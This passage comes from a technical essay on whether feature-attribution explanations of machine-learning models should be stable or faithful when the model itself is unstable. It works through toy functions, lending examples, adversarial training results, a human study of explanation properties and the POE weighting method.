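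Sparsity may also raise the score. The paper's formula divides entry by entry, which magnifies changes in tiny attributions, and adversarial training produced more attributions close to zero. Bhusal and colleagues publish only the ratio, so readers can't tell whether the explanations themselves became less stable. They could tell if the paper reported the change in the attributions and the change in the logits separately.

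Blurring reduced the score compared with adversarial training alone, for both the gradient and integrated gradients, but in the main results the score stayed above the ordinary model's. Fidelity, measured by removing the top-ranked pixels, changed little for the gradient under adversarial training and improved for integrated gradients on two of the three datasets.

The researchers also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the map made them trust the model's classification. The average was 2.02 for the ordinary models, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 percent found the one from the model with blurring the easiest to understand. The researchers didn't test whether the students understood the models better.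 *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region, and people might trust such a map if it looks clean.

### The costs of a different model

Retraining cannot explain a decision that a model has already made. Suppose a lender refused an applicant using the original rippled line. The gradient of that line is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = π/50, while the gradient of the flattened version is 1.5 and 0.5 at the same points. Using the new model's explanation for the old model's decision therefore gives an error of 4.5 at both points and the wrong sign at the second. This is the smallest error the lower bound allows for an explanation with a max-sensitivity of 1. Developers avoid this problem only if the smoother model also makes the decisions, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that developers are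 not always free to change the model.

The smoother model may also make worse decisions. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9 to 79.9 percent on FMNIST, from 90.9 to 80.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 on ImageNette. R2ET appears to reduce predictive performance much less, but Chen, Guo and colleagues reported only models whose performance was close to the ordinary model's.

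Some tasks also contain real thresholds that a smooth model can't reproduce. Suppose the correct risk score rises by 4 points when utilization passes 80 percent. A model that is flat on either side and has a curvature of at most L needs a transition at least 4/√L wide. To keep the gradient from changing by more than 1 when utilization changes by one percentage point, L must be at most 100. The transition then spans at least 40 percentage points, which would be 60 to 100 percent at its narrowest if it is centred on the threshold.

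An applicant at 79 percent would get a penalty of 1.8 points instead of none. If the threshold comes from a rule that the lender must apply, the penalty is an error in the decision, no matter how stable the explanation is. If the threshold is only a quirk of the training data, the smoother model may be more accurate.

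## Should the explanation of an unstable model be stable?

People who have to explain a model's decisions often cannot change the model. If it is unstable, their explanations can either reflect that instability or smooth it out. Researchers disagree about which is better, largely because they want explanations for different purposes.

### The case for letting explanations change

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* argues that we should demand robust attributions only when the model itself is robust. An explanation meant to describe what the model does, and not just what the user expects, should reflect abrupt changes in the model's behaviour. The paper makes this argument in defence of the gradient, which lost popularity because its attributions for images and text looked noisy. It traces the noise to the data, because replacing a word or masking a pixel is a discrete step, and a network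 may behave very differently after it.

This rule depends on what counts as a robust model. The gradient of the two-ratings model can reverse while the output barely changes, so the model is robust when judged by its output but not by its gradient. The rule makes sense only if we judge the model's robustness by the behaviour that the attribution describes.

Subhash and colleagues put faithfulness first, though they do not exempt unstable models from the demand for robust explanations. A strict limit on how fast attributions may change would prevent explanations from reflecting small input changes, even those that change the prediction. They therefore recommend maximising robustness subject to a minimum level of faithfulness.

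On the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the gradient is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = π/50. If we allow a gradient error of at most 2, the attributions at the two points must differ by at least 6, and the explainer 1 + 3 cos(50x) attains this minimum. If we instead require perfect robustness, the attribution must be constant, and the most faithful constant is 1, with an error of 5 at both points.

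### The case for stability

People rarely study an explanation just to understand a single input. In their *EXSUM* paper, Zhou and colleagues concede that a decision tree may need different explanations for inputs that are close together, but they point out that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct.

Their measurements show that varying attributions are hard to learn from. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48. A reader might infer that more positive words, such as "flawless", get at least as much. Across the dataset, this was true of only 3.1 percent of such words. The rule held 90 percent of the time only if it allowed any value from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be very informative.

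Those attributions came from different sentences, so a low max-sensitivity within each sentence would not have made the rule reliable. Ease of learning is not enough either. Zhou and colleagues note that an explanation that gives every feature an attribution of zero is trivially understandable and completely wrong.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found LIME and SHAP unstable in their experiments, also ask whether explanations should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise, which matters in some images but not in others. They think there is probably no absolute answer to whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. Someone debugging the model needs to see them, but someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs to see what the model uses consistently.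 In that second case, the explanation may have to be even more robust than the model.

The second half of this argument assumes that a model's consistent behaviour is a good guide to the phenomenon. But a model may consistently rely on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, which has nothing to do with the disease. And if the phenomenon has a real threshold, a model that captures it will be unstable exactly there.

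### Do robust explanations lead to faithful ones?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for robustness in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, even when nobody has defined exactly what to test for. A method should find the same mechanism on every run and under perturbations, because otherwise the finding may be noise.

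The constant list (9.5, 0, 0, 0), which attributes every refused loan to credit history, meets this standard perfectly. It is still wrong, because resetting delinquency lowers the refused applicant's score by 3, and repetition would never reveal the error.

Lee and colleagues concede that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron active in these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and both readings are reproducible. Only sentences unlike the training data can distinguish the two, so Lee and colleagues also require an interpretation to make predictions that could fail. The constant list fails this test as soon as someone resets delinquency. The failed prediction exposes the error, and robustness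 plays no part in exposing it.

Stability under perturbations is not necessary for an explanation to be correct. The exact gradient of the rippled line changes by 10 between two neighbouring points and is correct at both.

Still, robustness can help detect errors when the model is known to be stable. The loan formula's gradient changes by at most 0.57 when each feature moves by up to 0.1. If an explainer's attribution changes by 2 over such a move, the triangle inequality implies that its errors in estimating the gradient at the two inputs add up to at least 1.43. On an unstable model, the same change of 2 might match a real change in the gradient.

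### Which explanations help people?

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested the question on people. Instead of comparing existing explainers, they built explanations with chosen properties and measured how well people used them. They wrote the models as formulas, so they knew the correct answers. For what-if questions, they used a "trend plus wiggle":

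f(x) = Σ (5 sin(20x_d) + w_d x_d)

Each feature d contributes a straight trend with slope w_d and a wiggle that repeats every 0.31 units. The paper lists only four slopes (20, −1, −20 and 1), although it says the model has five features. For the first feature, the wiggle makes the actual slope vary between −80 and 120.

The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: faithful, robust, sparse (with few nonzero attributions), and both sparse and robust. They imposed the chosen property first, then made the explanation as faithful as they could. Here, an explanation is faithful if its attributions, multiplied by the feature values and summed, reproduce the model's output near the input. For the trend-plus-wiggle model, the faithful explanation was a line fitted around each input. The robust explanation was the list of trend slopes, a well-chosen constant explanation. It was the same for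 every input, so its max-sensitivity was 0.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers ran the study on simulated users. Each was a small decision tree, at most two levels deep, that saw numbers rounded to one significant figure and learned from ten examples with correct answers. A second version, meant to represent people with little time or patience, used only the two largest attributions when adding up a prediction. Three tasks, three models and two kinds of simulated user gave 18 combinations. Ten of these showed differences between explanations, and they chose four to test on people.

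They recruited 287 participants online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. To prevent prior knowledge from affecting the results, the tasks concerned the health of imaginary aliens, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Each participant saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples and answered 30 questions. Each group had between 7 and 13 people.

The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, but it does report which differences were statistically significant:

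| Task | Best in simulation | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| Would the output rise or fall if a feature changed? | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not faithful | Robust beat the other three |
| What will the model predict? | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined | Faithful also beat robust |
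| The same, under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The result for forbidden features is the most convincing. The model used the forbidden feature in some cases and not in others. A robust explanation that never changes gives that feature the same attribution every time, so it can't show when the model used it.

The evidence that robust explanations help with what-if questions is weaker. Their advantage over faithful ones appeared only in the better-scoring half of each group, about four to six people. Splitting people by score also narrows the spread within each half, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The researchers also chose ten of the 30 questions because simulated users had answered them correctly with the favoured explanation, though they balanced these with ten that simulated users had got wrong with it and ten on which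 the explanation made no difference.

According to their written strategies, many participants given robust explanations ignored them and worked out the trends from the ten examples. Only eight people in the whole study described the obvious method for what-if questions, which is to compare the sign of the attribution with the direction of the change. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves people free to study the examples. If so, robust explanations helped partly because they didn't distract people.

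### The size of the what-if change

The robust explanation suited these questions because the changes were large. In a sample question, the alien's core temperature fell by 15, which spans about 48 wiggles. With a trend slope of 20, the trend alone lowers the output by 300, and the wiggle can alter that by at most 10. Even a slope of 1 gives a change of 15, which the wiggle can't reverse. The sign of the trend slope therefore always gives the correct answer for a change of this size.

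The advantage reverses for small changes. The table compares two rules for predicting direction, one using the sign of the trend slope and the other using the sign of the gradient. It shows how often each rule is right when a feature with a trend slope of 20 increases, assuming the feature is equally likely to start anywhere on the wiggle.

| Size of increase | Trend slope correct | Gradient correct |
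|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 15 | 100% | 56% |

Had the study asked about changes of 0.01, the robust explanation would have been little better than a coin toss.

The trend slopes count as the less faithful explanation in this study only because the researchers measured fidelity close to the input. If infidelity were measured for changes of 15, the trend slopes would score much better than the gradient. The gradient can predict a change of 1,800 for the first feature, while the true change is always between 290 and 310. The what-if result is therefore poor evidence that people sometimes benefit from less faithful explanations. As with smoothing, the explanation that helped was the one faithful to the changes people were asked about.

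### Choosing a balance

If different tasks need different explanations, users need a way to choose. Tadesse and colleagues propose one called POE (Property Optimized Explanations), which computes the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. With fidelity and robustness only, the sum is

λ_F Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ_R Σₙ,ₘ s(xₙ, xₘ) ‖wₙ − wₘ‖²

Here wₙ is the attribution for input xₙ. The first term penalises gradient error, and the second penalises differences between the explanations of different inputs, where s sets how much each pair counts. The user chooses the weights λ_F and λ_R, which sum to 1 in the main experiments. Further terms can penalise complexity, or differences between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels.

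For the rippled line at x = 0 and x = π/50, with the pair counted once and s = 1, the best attributions are 1 + t and 1 − t, where t = 5λ_F / (λ_F + 2λ_R).

| Weight on robustness | Attributions | Difference between them | Gradient error at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and −4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3.5 and −1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Just below 1 | about 1 and 1 | about 0 | about 5 |

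In every row, the two errors sum to the earlier lower bound, so the method loses no more fidelity than necessary on this example. At a weight of 1, the fidelity term disappears and any constant explanation is optimal, even a nonsensical one.

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad and LIME on eight formulas, including polynomials, waves and exponentials. On most of them, only POE covered the full range of optimal compromises between faithfulness and robustness. Users of SmoothGrad and LIME can adjust only the size of the neighbourhood, and on some formulas this made explanations both less faithful and less robust.

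The function eˣ shows how SmoothGrad can fail this way. Averaging its gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the gradient by e^(σ²/2). With σ = 1, every attribution is 1.65 times the true gradient, so the explanation is less faithful, and the differences between explanations at different inputs also grow by 65 percent.

POE has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the scores used to judge it. "Robust" also had an unusual meaning here, because the researchers set s to 1 for every pair of inputs, however far apart. The penalty therefore favoured the same explanation everywhere instead of similar explanations for nearby inputs. They also offered a penalty on the largest difference, which resembles max-sensitivity but still compares all the inputs.

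The fixed-set version needs all the inputs in advance. For new inputs, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from examples. They treat the model's gradients as noisy observations of an explanation that varies more slowly. In tests that included an image classifier, the results approached those of the fixed-set version as the number of example inputs grew.

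The paper calls this control over the balance transparent, but the weights are hard to interpret. In the two-point example, a weight of 1/3 on robustness halves the swing in the attributions. With 100 inputs, all compared equally, the same weight would remove 98 percent of the variation, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Subhash and colleagues recommend a limit on the acceptable error instead, which is easier to understand and justify.

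### An auditor and a rejected applicant

Tadesse and colleagues recommend faithful explanations for auditing and robust ones for what-if reasoning, but they take both recommendations from Nofshin and colleagues, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

The recommendation is sound for an auditor, who needs to see where the model treats similar applicants differently. Suppose a lender's model adds a point to a woman's risk score only if her utilization is above 80 percent. For two women at 79 and 81 percent, the correct attributions for gender are 0 and 1. A stable explanation might give both ½, which would wrongly suggest that gender affected the first decision and understate its effect on the second. If it gave both 0, the auditor would miss the discrimination.

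The auditor must also choose the right test of fidelity. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* describes a credit model that gives everyone in one ethnic group a low score. If most people in that group also have low incomes, an explanation that mentions only income may match the model's scores closely and make the model look unbiased. Testing on realistic applicants makes the omission harder to detect, because income and ethnicity rarely vary separately among them. The auditor should change ethnicity alone and check whether the explanation predicts how the model's score changes.

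A rejected applicant needs to know what to change, and the best explanation depends on how large a change is possible. Suppose the rippled line is a lender's risk score, x is credit utilization, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.55. An applicant at 56.5 percent utilization scores 0.565. The gradient there is −4, which suggests that lowering utilization would raise the score. Correcting the applicant's record down by one point would indeed raise it by 0.038. But if the applicant can pay off enough debt to lower utilization by 50 points, the score falls by 0.51, so the stable attribution of 1 is far more useful. The lender could also run the model on the applicant's plan and report the result, which would be more accurate than either attribution.

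The trend can't always explain why the lender refused someone. An applicant at 53.4 percent scores 0.634 and is refused, while another at 59.7 percent scores 0.497 and is approved. On the trend alone, the first applicant would have scored 0.534 and been approved. The ripple caused the refusal, so an explanation that leaves it out gives the wrong reason and hides the applicant's best ground for complaint.
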